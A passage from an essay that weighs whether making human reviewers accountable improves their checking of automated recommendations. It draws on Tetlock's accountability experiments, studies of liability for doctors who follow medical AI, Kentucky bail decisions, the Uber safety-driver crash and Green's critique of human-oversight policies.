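Cummings sees the primacy effect as "akin to automation bias", and the comparison is somewhat persuasive. A recommendation that a reviewer sees before the case can act as a first impression. In three experiments, Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) found that people with an initial leaning judged later information in favour of that leaning, and concluded that this distortion is one cause of primacy effects. A reviewer who has just read "low risk" might likewise find a worrying fact less worrying. If accountability helps people resist their own first impressions, it may also help reviewers resist an automated recommendation.

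But Tetlock gave every participant all the evidence, so they only had to weigh it fairly. A reviewer often has to find the evidence, perhaps by telephoning a witness whom the software never mentioned, and an omission error may leave no sign in the file. The murder-trial experiment therefore supports the claim that accountable people will notice a contradiction already in the file better than it supports the claim that they will look outside it.

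A machine's recommendation also differs from early evidence in a trial because the machine has a track record. Evidence deserves no extra weight for coming early, so ignoring the order is always an improvement. But a reviewer who learned to ignore software that is right 98% of the time would probably do worse, because its recommendations deserve a lot of weight.

Cummings acknowledges that the earlier accountability studies concerned people's judgements of other people and didn't involve automation. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, also thinks it is unclear whether the earlier findings carry over. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) did test accountability with an automated aid, in a flight simulator, and found fewer errors in some conditions.

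### Does more thought mean fewer errors?

Removing a first-impression bias makes people more consistent, but the murder trial had no known right answer, so the experiment could not show whether their verdicts were more accurate. Tetlock's later study with Jae Il Kim, *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (1987), could measure accuracy. Participants saw how real people had answered 16 items on a personality test and predicted their other answers. Those who knew beforehand that they would have to justify their predictions were more accurate than those who expected no questions or learned of them only afterwards. Tetlock and Boettger report that accountability also made people's confidence more realistic, and that more complex thinking accounted for the improvements. This is probably the best support from the early experiments for the last step of the argument,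 because the extra thought led to more right answers.

Two years later, Tetlock and Boettger showed that the same way of thinking can make judgement worse. They asked 160 undergraduates to predict, among other things, the grades of a student called Robert. Some participants learned only that Robert studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Others also learned that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, that friends thought him honest and that his longest relationship had lasted two months. At least 80% of people who rated these extra details beforehand considered each one useless for predicting grades.

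Irrelevant details tend to pull people's predictions towards the average, which psychologists call the dilution effect. The effect was stronger in accountable participants. They let Robert's tennis weaken a conclusion that his hours of study supported, although the experimenters had told everyone that they didn't have to use the information. They also responded more to details that did matter, such as whether Robert found his courses boring. Tetlock and Boettger concluded that accountability led people to use more information but didn't make them better at judging which information was useful.

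That is a serious difficulty for the argument, because scrutiny means telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Suppose software correctly rates a man as dangerous, and a conscientious officer reads the whole file and learns that he is punctual and fond of gardening. If those details make the officer think he is less dangerous, the extra reading has made the decision worse. Accountability should help most when the file contains relevant evidence that has been neglected, and least when only one or two facts matter. A reviewer can't always know in advance which kind of file they have.

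Tetlock and Kim's participants did become more accurate, so the dilution experiment doesn't refute the hopeful view. But it means that employers who want better checks may have to teach reviewers what to look for, as well as warn them that they will be questioned.

### What ownership adds

Reviewers can prepare carefully for questions about a decision without caring much about it. People who recommend clear responsibility usually hope that reviewers will also come to feel that the decision is theirs, and will check it even when nobody is likely to ask. Research on psychological ownership suggests where that feeling might come from. Pierce, Dirks and Kostova, in *Towards a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations*, define it as the state in which a person feels that something, or a piece of it, is "theirs". The person doesn't have to own it legally, and it can be an idea, a job or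 a responsibility. They cite an observation from the 1930s that young children regarded a nursery rhyme as their own if they had heard it first, and thought that nobody else could sing it without permission.

In a later article, *The State of Psychological Ownership*, Pierce, Kostova and Dirks argue that people come to feel that something is theirs by controlling it, getting to know it closely and investing themselves in it. For someone reviewing a risk score, control would mean being able to change the result. Close knowledge would mean knowing the circumstances of the person being scored and something about how the software arrived at its answer. Investment might mean having written their own assessment before seeing the score.

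A signature alone may supply none of these. A clerk who signed 200 automated decisions a day, with no power to alter them, would know almost nothing about any one case and contribute only a name. The signature would assign responsibility on paper, and it may raise a in the model above because investigators would know whom to question. But there is little reason to expect it to make the clerk feel that the decisions are theirs.

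Tetlock and colleagues had accountable participants sign their names to strengthen their sense of personal accountability. But those participants already expected to justify their opinions to another person in a recorded conversation, so the experiment can't show the effect of a signature alone.

Felt responsibility could matter most where accountability is weak. Suppose that errors are hard to trace, with a at 0.2, so that the reviewer's expected penalty for an uncaught error is 20. If the reviewer would also feel guilt equivalent to a loss of 50, whether or not anyone traced the error, the gain from checking becomes 0.02 × 0.8 × (20 + 50) = 1.12. The reviewer now checks, even though errors are still hard to trace. This works only if the reviewer expects to learn of the error, or can at least imagine it vividly.

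There was little evidence that ownership has such effects when Pierce and colleagues set out the theory. Managers and consultants had credited ownership with better quality and productivity, and the manager of a General Motors components plant had credited it with dramatic gains, but Pierce and colleagues acknowledged that the existing literature didn't verify these claims. They also cautioned that a manager with strong feelings of ownership might refuse to share information or authority, much like a child who won't share toys.

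People also tend to rate things they own more favourably than similar things they don't own, according to research that Pierce and colleagues cite. A reviewer who feels that the recommendation is theirs might therefore be slower to find fault with it. It would be safer for reviewers to feel that they own the job of catching errors, or the welfare of the person in the file. The officers near Seville accepted the score even though they had interviewed Escarraman at length, and so knew far more about the case and had put more effort into it than a clerk working from forms would have. Nobody knows how responsible they felt, but their decision is a reason to doubt that familiarity and effort are enough to make people scrutinise a score.

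### Why fewer people might check more

Cummings thinks accountability in complex systems will mostly come from an organisation's structure and its senior managers' policies, which interface designers don't control. The one tangible step she offers designers is to involve few people in each decision. She bases this advice on social loafing, but the checking model supports it even if nobody is lazy.

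Suppose the reviewer whose errors are easy to trace, and whose expected gain from checking was 1.44, is joined by a second reviewer with the same skill and the same penalty. If the first reviewer checks, only a fifth of the errors remain, so the chance of an error in a case that reaches the second reviewer falls from 0.02 to about 0.004. The gain from a second check falls to about 0.29, which is too little to make that check worthwhile. The first reviewer can reason in the same way about the second, because an error the first reviewer misses will do no harm if the second finds it later. Each therefore has a good reason to check only if the other doesn't, and neither checks if each assumes that the other will.

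Assigning one reviewer removes this problem between colleagues, but that person can still leave the work to the software, and has no one to catch their mistakes. With d at 0.8, one careful person misses 20% of the machine's errors, while two would miss 4% if each missed errors independently of the other. For a decision about life support or a violent husband, that difference may justify the risk of loafing.

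An organisation might keep both reviewers but give them different tasks. One could compare the score with the medical certificate while the other phoned the neighbours, and each would know that nobody else was doing the same check.

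## The argument that accountability produces effort and self-protection instead

People who expect to answer for a decision want the questioning to go well. They can try to catch the machine's errors, but they can also agree with whatever the questioner thinks, or follow the machine and point to its recommendation if something goes wrong. Sceptics argue that accountable people often protect themselves in the last two ways, and that even those who work harder may not find more errors. Much of the sceptics' evidence comes from Philip Tetlock and his co-authors, whose experiments are also the best early support for accountability.

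### Three responses to an audience

Tetlock and colleagues asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some believed their answers were confidential. The rest expected to justify their opinions to another participant, whom the experimenters described as liberal, described as conservative or did not describe. The experimenters also had some people write down their thoughts before stating a position and others do so afterwards.

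The table shows average scores for complexity and position, both on a scale from 1 to 7. The complexity score rates people's written thoughts, and a higher position score means more liberal views.

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, position first | Position, thoughts first | Position, position first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
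| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Among people who wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, those who knew their audience's views moved towards them. Those who didn't know the audience's views showed the most complex thinking of any group, which is the self-criticism that supporters of accountability hope for. But people who had already stated a position had simpler thoughts if they expected questions than if they didn't, apparently because they were collecting reasons why they had been right.

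Two results surprised Tetlock and colleagues, and both support the sceptics. First, people shifted towards a known audience's views only if they had first had time to think, whereas the researchers had expected them to do so more or less automatically, to save effort. This suggests that people were working to see the issues as their listener would, and a manager who measured only the time they took might have mistaken that work for diligence. Second, committing to a position simplified people's thinking only if they were also accountable for it.

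The differences are fairly small, and even the most complex group averaged only about 2 out of 7. Political opinions also have no right answers, so the experiment can't show that conformity or defensiveness led to mistakes. But similar defensiveness can arise at work. A reviewer who has already clicked "agree" has taken a position, and may respond to a later audit mostly by defending it. Tetlock and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment by Frederick Fox and Barry Staw in which decision-makers put the most resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board.

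Some evidence suggests that professionals conform too. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment that simulated a meeting about an advertisement with people who worked at advertising agencies. It reports that accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, and did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information.

### The conditions, and an ordinary office

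*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the research and concluded that accountability is most likely to produce self-critical thought when people learn early that they will have to explain their judgement to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be reasonably well informed, have a legitimate reason for asking, and be interested in accuracy and in how people reached the judgement rather than in a particular result.

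In a hypothetical insurance office, software recommends paying or refusing each claim and a clerk approves the recommendation. The office can easily tell clerks in advance that someone will audit their work, but reaching them before they form an opinion is harder because the recommendation is usually on the screen when they open the file. They probably know what their manager thinks of overrides, especially if the office bought the software to save time. An auditor can see in a minute whether a clerk filled in every box, but checking whether the claim was genuine might take as long as the original decision. Auditors who see only the clerk's file are no better informed than the clerk. Clerks who think the audit exists to find someone to blame may not consider it legitimate.

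Real offices have had similar problems. Robodebt's managers counted completed reviews and savings, neither of which depended on whether a debt was correct. There seem to be no good figures for how many offices meet Lerner and Tetlock's conditions, so the sceptics can't prove that such offices are rare. An office that meets most of the conditions may also get some of the benefit. But an office is unlikely to meet them by accident. A job description that makes the clerk "responsible for the final decision" meets at most the condition about advance warning.

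### More thought about the wrong things

Even if an office gets people to think harder, Tetlock and Boettger's dilution experiment suggests that the extra thought can do harm. Participants predicted the grade of a student called Robert, and the average grade was 3.0. With only his study hours to go on, accountable participants predicted a grade 0.62 away from that average, and unaccountable ones 0.58 away. With useless details about him added, the gap shrank to 0.32 for unaccountable participants and 0.11 for accountable ones, who had disregarded most of the useful information in his study hours.

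A second scenario is closer to the work of reviewing risk scores. Participants rated how likely a psychotherapy patient called David was to abuse a child, on an 11-point scale where 6 meant no more or less likely than anyone else. Some learned that he had violent sexual fantasies and a serious drinking problem, and others learned reassuring facts about him. With only this evidence, accountable participants' ratings were on average 2.55 points from the midpoint. When they also read that David had an IQ of 110, had hurt his back skiing and liked to tell jokes, the distance fell to 0.45. For unaccountable participants, it fell only from 2.35 to 1.45.

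The notes that accountable participants wrote show that they were working hard to find a use for every detail about Robert. One decided that his cheerfulness was a sign of superficiality and therefore of poor grades. Another thought his occasional tennis showed that he had a lot of energy, which would help him.

Tetlock and Boettger tested whether accountable people were just playing safe by staying near the middle of the scale. They gave some participants extra details that supported an extreme prediction, such as that a student who worked long hours also loved his courses. Accountable people then made more extreme predictions than the others, so they weren't just playing safe.

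Tetlock and Boettger also offer a more charitable explanation. People don't usually mention irrelevant things in conversation, so participants might reasonably have assumed that the experimenter had included Robert's tennis for a reason. If so, the experiment partly measured politeness, and dilution might be weaker in real work. I doubt it would be much weaker in an office. A clerk can just as reasonably assume that whoever designed the form had a reason for including each box, and a clerk who expects to be questioned may feel that it is risky to ignore any box.

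### Errors that effort can't reach

In *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability*, the accounting researcher S. Jane Kennedy (1993) suggested a way to predict when extra effort will help. Kennedy distinguished biases caused by too little effort from those caused by the information people have or how they use it. The first kind occurs when people have decided that thinking harder isn't worth the trouble. Accountability makes it more worthwhile, so it should reduce these biases. It should do little about the second kind, because it doesn't change what people know, what they remember or what is in front of them.

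Kennedy tested one bias of each kind. Recency is the tendency to give too much weight to the evidence seen last. People can correct it by reviewing the rest, and accountability eliminated it in MBA students. The curse of knowledge is the inability to disregard what one already knows. For example, an auditor who knows that a company went bankrupt may find it hard to judge what an earlier auditor should have noticed. Accountability didn't reduce this bias in students or professional auditors.

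The professional auditors had shown no recency in the first place. Kennedy guesses that they brought careful habits from a job in which people constantly question their work. If that is right, making experienced professionals a little more accountable may achieve less than experiments on students suggest, because they have already had most of the benefit.

The difference between the two kinds of bias matters for machine errors. Suppose that software recommends stopping a man's disability payments because he missed two appointments, and the file contains a hospital letter showing that he was having surgery on both dates. A hurried reviewer might not open the letter, but one who expected questions probably would. Now suppose that the letter is missing from the file because the hospital sent it to an office that has since closed. An accountable reviewer can read the whole file twice and write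 a page of reasons, and will still stop the payments.

An accountable reviewer might telephone the man and ask why he hadn't come, which would turn the second version into the first. So Kennedy's line can move, depending on whether the reviewer has permission to call, time to do it and some reason to suspect that anything is missing. Nothing in the file would have given this reviewer such a reason.

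Some errors are hard to classify. A trainee doctor may see a faint shadow on a scan but lack the knowledge to interpret it. Automation bias could come from either a lack of effort or wrong information. Some reviewers copy the recommendation to save work. Others check carefully but believe that the software is right 99% of the time when it is right 90% of the time, and they may go on trusting it too much however accountable they are.

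The curse of knowledge may also explain why it is difficult to form an independent opinion after seeing a recommendation. Kennedy didn't test this, but a risk score is the sort of information people would struggle to ignore once they had read it. Kennedy later found that asking people to explain why a particular outcome might *not* occur removed the curse of knowledge. An office could try asking reviewers for one reason why the recommendation might be wrong.

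### The answer that is easiest to defend

An accountable reviewer may be trying to stay out of trouble as well as to get the answer right, and this can lead them to accept a recommendation they think is wrong.

Suppose that a reviewer believes a recommendation has a chance q of being wrong. The blame for following a wrong recommendation is F, and the blame for overriding a right one is R. A reviewer who only wants to avoid blame overrides if

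q × F > (1 − q) × R

If F and R are equal, the reviewer overrides whenever the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. But if people are forgiving towards someone who followed the system, F might be 20 and R might be 80. The reviewer then overrides only when q is above 80%, so someone who was 70% sure that the machine was wrong would still accept its answer. Doubling both penalties would leave the threshold at 80%. Harsher accountability may lead the reviewer to check more carefully, but it won't make them more willing to act on what they find.

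*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested whether people are more forgiving towards those who follow a machine. It presented a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 American adults with the case of a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as high, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, and a higher rating implied less risk of liability.

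Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, later repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany.

| What the AI advised, and what the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |
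| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |

In all three samples, respondents judged a doctor who harmed a patient by accepting standard advice more reasonable than one who harmed a patient by rejecting it. Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. These doctors agreed, rating the doctor who accepted the advice 6.03 and the one who rejected it 5.31. This fits the sceptics' suspicion that R is larger than F.

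The advantage of following the machine is smaller than it looks, though. A doctor who rejects standard advice also gives an unusual dose, so the low rating in the second row partly reflects disapproval of unusual treatment. The last two rows help to separate this from disapproval of rejecting the AI. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, rejecting it and giving the standard one did not protect the doctor. Rejecting was rated slightly worse than accepting in 2020, and by 2023 the difference had almost vanished. The gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice also fell among Americans, from 1.90 points to 0.71. Opinions may have changed, but the two surveys also worded the question differently.

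These ratings measure blame after a patient has been harmed, but a doctor also cares how likely the harm is. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is very confident that standard advice would injure the patient may still do better by rejecting it, since a patient who recovers has nothing to sue about. That protects patients in the clearest cases, but a doctor with only a moderate doubt is more tempted to follow the standard advice.

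A radiologist's legally safest choice can depend on what the AI flags. A study led by Michael Bernstein at Brown University gave more than 1,300 people a hypothetical malpractice case. They considered radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Bernstein adds that this could leave radiologists worse off than if they had missed it without any AI. This gives radiologists a reason to act on every abnormality the AI flags, including false alarms. Some patients would benefit, but others would have needless scans or biopsies. In signal detection terms, radiologists would be more willing to report abnormalities but no better at recognising them.

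In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, physicians were wary of the legal risk when their own assessment differed from the AI's recommendation, and one asked "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" But a psychiatrist in the same study thought that a doctor who simply trusted the machine would still be at fault if the patient died by suicide. If most doctors agree with the psychiatrist, F is larger than the surveys suggest, and doctors have less reason to defer.

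### Bail judges in Kentucky

Surveys of jurors can show that deferring is safer, but not that professionals defer for that reason. The best evidence on that comes from American judges deciding whether an arrested person must pay money to leave jail. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) analysed about 131,000 such decisions made in Kentucky between March 2011 and June 2013. Throughout that time, officials used the same checklist to rate each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again as low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges not demand money from defendants with low or moderate ratings. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

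Because the ratings were already available before this change, researchers can use it to test whether recommendations influence judges only by informing them. If so, a recommendation based on a rating the judge already knew should have had no effect. But the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by about half. Some of the increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored the ratings, which the law now required them to consider. After allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also became about 15 percentage points more common for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, even though judges could hardly have learned anything new from their ratings.

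Albright explains this with a model in which judges fear public criticism. A judge looks foolish if someone they released commits a crime, but less so if the state had recommended the release. As an invented example, suppose that half of defendants can't pay money bail, and that a judge gives jailing someone a weight of 10 and being blamed for a bad release a weight of 100. Demanding money then has an expected weight of 5, so the judge demands it from anyone with more than a 5% chance of misconduct. If the recommendation halves the blame, the threshold rises to 10%. A defendant with a 7% chance is now released without paying, although the judge's estimate of the danger hasn't changed.

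The judges' behaviour fits this model, but nobody measured how exposed they felt. They may have changed their decisions because they learned from the law how much risk the state was willing to accept and thought they ought to respect it. Having to give a reason for an override may also have deterred a few busy judges. In a shorter summary, Albright says more cautiously that the results are consistent with recommendations changing "the cost of certain decisions", which would cover all of these explanations.

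It also isn't clear that the judges were wrong to follow the recommendation. Following it kept more low-risk people out of jail, as the legislature wanted. A self-protective decision can be good if the recommendation is good.

Elections test accountability more directly, because voters can dismiss a judge. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants. The number of defendants who missed court or committed crimes while awaiting trial changed little. However, the judges may not have been thinking of the algorithm. Voters tend to punish leniency, so a nervous judge might have detained the same people without any advice.

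Following an algorithm is not always a failure of scrutiny. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* reports that in another bail study by the same three economists, only a small fraction of judges outperformed the algorithm. The other judges might have made better decisions by overriding it less.

### Wanting to look objective

People may prefer a machine's answer for a report that someone else will examine, even if they would rely on it less for their own purposes. Aghazadeh and colleagues tested this by asking people to imagine they owned a house and to value it, either to decide whether to sell it or to apply for a business loan. The researchers treated the loan application as the more accountable task because an outsider would review it. Participants gave an estimate, saw advice from either an algorithm or an estate agent, and then gave a final estimate.

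The study measured how far people moved towards the advice. Someone who started at $300,000, saw a recommendation of $340,000 and finished at $330,000 would have moved three-quarters of the way. When participants had no information about the adviser's accuracy, they moved further towards the algorithm's recommendation for the loan application than for the sale.

Aghazadeh and colleagues suspected that people chose the algorithm because it seemed objective, so in a further experiment on the loan application they told some participants to aim for objectivity and others for accuracy. Those aiming for objectivity preferred the algorithm to the estate agent more strongly. The result is small but supports the sceptics, because a reviewer who wants an answer that looks unbiased may care less about whether it is right.

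The paper is about managers, but the task was designed for members of the public. Applying for a loan also differs from selling a house in more ways than accountability, and the experiment did not test whether anyone noticed a bad valuation. Stating an accuracy rate increased people's reliance on the estate agent in both tasks, but had less effect on their reliance on the algorithm in the loan application, perhaps because people who expected a review paid more attention to the fact that the algorithm was sometimes wrong.

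### Not wanting to know

Self-protection can start before the decision, when people choose what to look at. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers for real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. They could see an AI's prediction of whether a borrower would default and an explanation of that prediction. Some explanations showed that the AI had marked borrowers down for being women or not being white. Participants who saw this were more likely to override the AI, even though following its recommendation would have made the most money.

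Chan also varied participants' bonuses. According to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the research, some received a fixed 50 cents and others received a dollar that depended on repayment. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment sought out the predictions but avoided the explanations. They avoided them less when the explanations seemed purely financial or the borrowers' race and sex were hidden. They seem to have wanted to profit from the predictions without learning whether they were discriminatory.

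Participants had a financial incentive rather than full accountability, because nobody was going to ask for their reasons. Their position most resembles that of a reviewer who is accountable only for results. That reviewer gains nothing from discovering a problem that doesn't affect the results, and may lose a convenient excuse. If a manager were going to ask why the software had turned a woman down, avoiding the software's explanation would be much riskier.

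Chan also found a more innocent reason for neglecting explanations. In a second experiment, people undervalued explanations even when these would have helped them use information they already had better. They seem not to have worked out in advance how an explanation could be useful. Telling such people that they will be held responsible might not help, but showing them a case where an explanation exposed an error might.

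### Is it only bad design?

Supporters of accountability can accept nearly all of this evidence and reply that it shows what happens when organisations hold people accountable in the wrong way. Tetlock and Mellers take roughly this view. They call accountability "no panacea" and expect any useful version to need careful design and field trials.

Many of the faults look correctable. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason only if they overrode the recommendation. Requiring a reason when they followed it too would remove part of the advantage of agreeing. Auditors could look for bad acceptances as well as bad overrides, which would bring F closer to R. Chan's lender could have asked its loan officers to sign off on the explanation as well as the loan.

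Organisations can also influence how outsiders judge their staff. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment in which mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed something that AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI, about 75% of jurors found against them, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. When the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result, 53% did. The second procedure makes it safer to disagree with the AI and lets the radiologist form an opinion first.

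However, recording an opinion may lead some radiologists to reject a correct warning to avoid admitting that their first reading was wrong. Tetlock and colleagues found that accountable people defend their positions, and a radiologist who has recorded an opinion has taken one. A hospital could reduce this risk by treating a change of mind after the second reading as normal and not counting it against anyone.

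Sceptics can fairly answer that "badly designed" is too easy an explanation if supporters apply it only after a scheme has failed. To make the explanation testable, supporters would have to specify a good design beforehand, then show that reviewers working under it catch more errors without wrongly overriding more good recommendations. Employers also cannot control some of the audiences that reviewers worry about. A hospital can write a fair audit policy, but its doctors will still think about juries, and the voters who elect a judge may care far more about one terrible crime than about a thousand sensible releases.

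Better design can help prevent errors that reviewers make because they want to please their manager or blame the software, but it can't supply the hospital letter missing from the disability file. To catch that error, the reviewer would need a way to find out what happened and the power to keep the payments going in the meantime.

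## The argument that responsibility must come with control

Suppose an agency makes the disability reviewer personally responsible for every payment stopped by mistake, but provides no telephone, no access to hospital records and no power to continue payments. The reviewer has a strong motive to catch mistakes but no means of doing so. Critics argue that naming a responsible human achieves little unless that person can understand, question and change the decision. They often add that the arrangement is unjust, because the reviewer takes the blame for a mistake that only other people could have prevented.

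Holding people responsible for things they can't control can be unfair and still improve their work. A factory that fined inspectors for every faulty part, including parts they had no way of testing, would treat them unfairly. But it might ship fewer faulty parts if the inspectors became more careful about the ones they could test. So showing that someone had little control doesn't prove that accountability wouldn't affect their work.

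### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can reliably reduce the risks of an AI system only if they meet four conditions. First, they need causal power, meaning they can change what the system does or its effects. A person whose stop button doesn't work, or whose objections the organisation always ignores, lacks this power. Second, they need to know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would avert it. Third, they need self-control, which they can lose through exhaustion or a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Fourth, they need suitable intentions. A racist overseer of university admissions might have the necessary power and knowledge but use them to reject good applicants.

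Sterz and colleagues hold that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible. Most philosophical accounts of responsibility require causation and knowledge, since it seems wrong to blame people for what they could not affect or could not have known about. On their view, an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. If they are right, an organisation can't assign responsibility first and expect effective checks to follow. It has to give overseers the power and knowledge they need, and moral responsibility comes with them.

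The conditions help distinguish similar cases. Robodebt's front-line staff knew about incorrect debts but, by one worker's account, could not correct them. The disability reviewer has neither the knowledge nor the power. The officers near Seville could raise the risk score and had the victim in front of them for hours, so lack of control excuses them much less.

A lazy reviewer who never opens the file also lacks knowledge, but can still be held responsible because of an earlier choice. When they decided not to open the file, they knew it was there and could have read it, so they are responsible for not looking and for the errors that looking would have revealed. The reviewer whose file is missing the hospital letter made no such choice.

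People's feelings may also depend on how much control they have. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash.

Whether someone has enough knowledge and power is a matter of degree, and it often depends on time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clearer idea of their role and more insight into how the AI marked. These were design workshops, so they can't show whether these changes would have made the marks fairer. But someone who has no time to read an answer can't make good use of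 the right to change its mark.

### The safety driver in Arizona

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car hit and killed a woman who was crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Video showed the driver looking down until moments before the impact. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault, but would not rule out charges against the driver.

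Two months later, a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board described how the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly. The car was a modified Volvo with its own automatic braking, which Uber's system disabled whenever it was driving. With that feature on, the Volvo would probably have stopped in time.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses this case to explain how blame can settle on the nearest human. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen without anyone planning it, because the operator is visible and was present, while the engineers who disabled the brakes had made their decision long before.

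The driver may have been partly to blame, since police believed she had been streaming a television show. She had a brake pedal, and she might have seen the pedestrian earlier if she had been watching the road. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The condition most in doubt is self-control. Elish cites decades of research showing that people are bad at sitting idle and then taking over at the last moment, and reports that Google changed its self-driving programme because it could not reasonably solve this problem. A company that knows this and still relies on a bored person as its last safeguard shares the fault, even if that person also behaved badly.

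The operator isn't always blamed. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. Elish points out that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also couldn't have known about the malfunction except from patients who felt pain. Elish expects moral crumple zones mostly immediately after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has examined the software.

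Experiments give the idea some support. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people blame drivers even for crashes they could not reasonably avoid. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, when an AI system was supervised rather than fully autonomous, participants held its supervisor more responsible for its wrongdoing and the other parties connected with it less responsible. This suggests that adding a human supervisor can protect everyone else from blame.

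But Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame*, found no special tendency to blame humans. In three studies with 628 people, participants blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, human or machine. In the third study, blaming one agent more went with blaming the other less. The findings may be compatible, because giving a machine a supervisor creates a norm that the supervisor should step in. The supervisor can then break that norm by failing to notice something.

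### Green's case against relying on oversight

Elish describes who gets blamed after an accident. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that governments invite this pattern of blame when they allow an algorithm on the condition that a human oversees it. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, proposals and guidelines. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight.

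Green first objects that people usually can't do what these policies expect. When police in London tried live facial recognition, officers judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Explaining an algorithm's output can lead people to trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Green also thinks judging a prediction is harder than making one, yet agencies often buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, then ask the same staff to spot its bad predictions.

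That last claim depends on the kind of error. It is plausible when a score predicts whether someone will commit a crime, because the answer isn't in the file. It is much less plausible when a document contradicts the decision. Anyone who reads a hospital letter can see that a man missed his appointment because he was in surgery, even if they couldn't predict who will miss appointments next year. Green also cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The evidence therefore suggests that people often fail at oversight, but it doesn't show that failure is inevitable.

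The second objection is that requiring human oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they kept their own discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because there is no reason to use a score that must not change any sentence, but letting it change sentences leaves the court's worries about its accuracy and fairness unresolved. The court could reply that a score can be one factor among several. But then judges would have to know how much weight they were giving it, and Green cites experiments in which people unknowingly shifted their attention towards whatever an algorithm emphasised.

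Oversight policies also move blame from the people who make and buy a system to the people who operate it. Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match. Representatives of the three companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the companies were more responsible than the officers because they had chosen to put such a tool into use.

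The 96% figure also counts against the detective. If 24 of every 25 matches are wrong, arresting someone based on a match alone is reckless, and the detective could have investigated further. The Detroit case is therefore a poor example of a person with no control. It is a better example of leaders using an employee's real mistake to avoid questions about their own.

Green adds that even perfect overseers would not justify some systems. If a city should not be tracking people's faces at all, an officer who removes every false match only makes the tracking more efficient. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the algorithm in writing, provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and then win approval in a public review. This would put the burden on people who can refuse to buy the system. It would not settle who looks at individual files once the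 system is running, though Green accepts that humans should still make or supervise many of these decisions.

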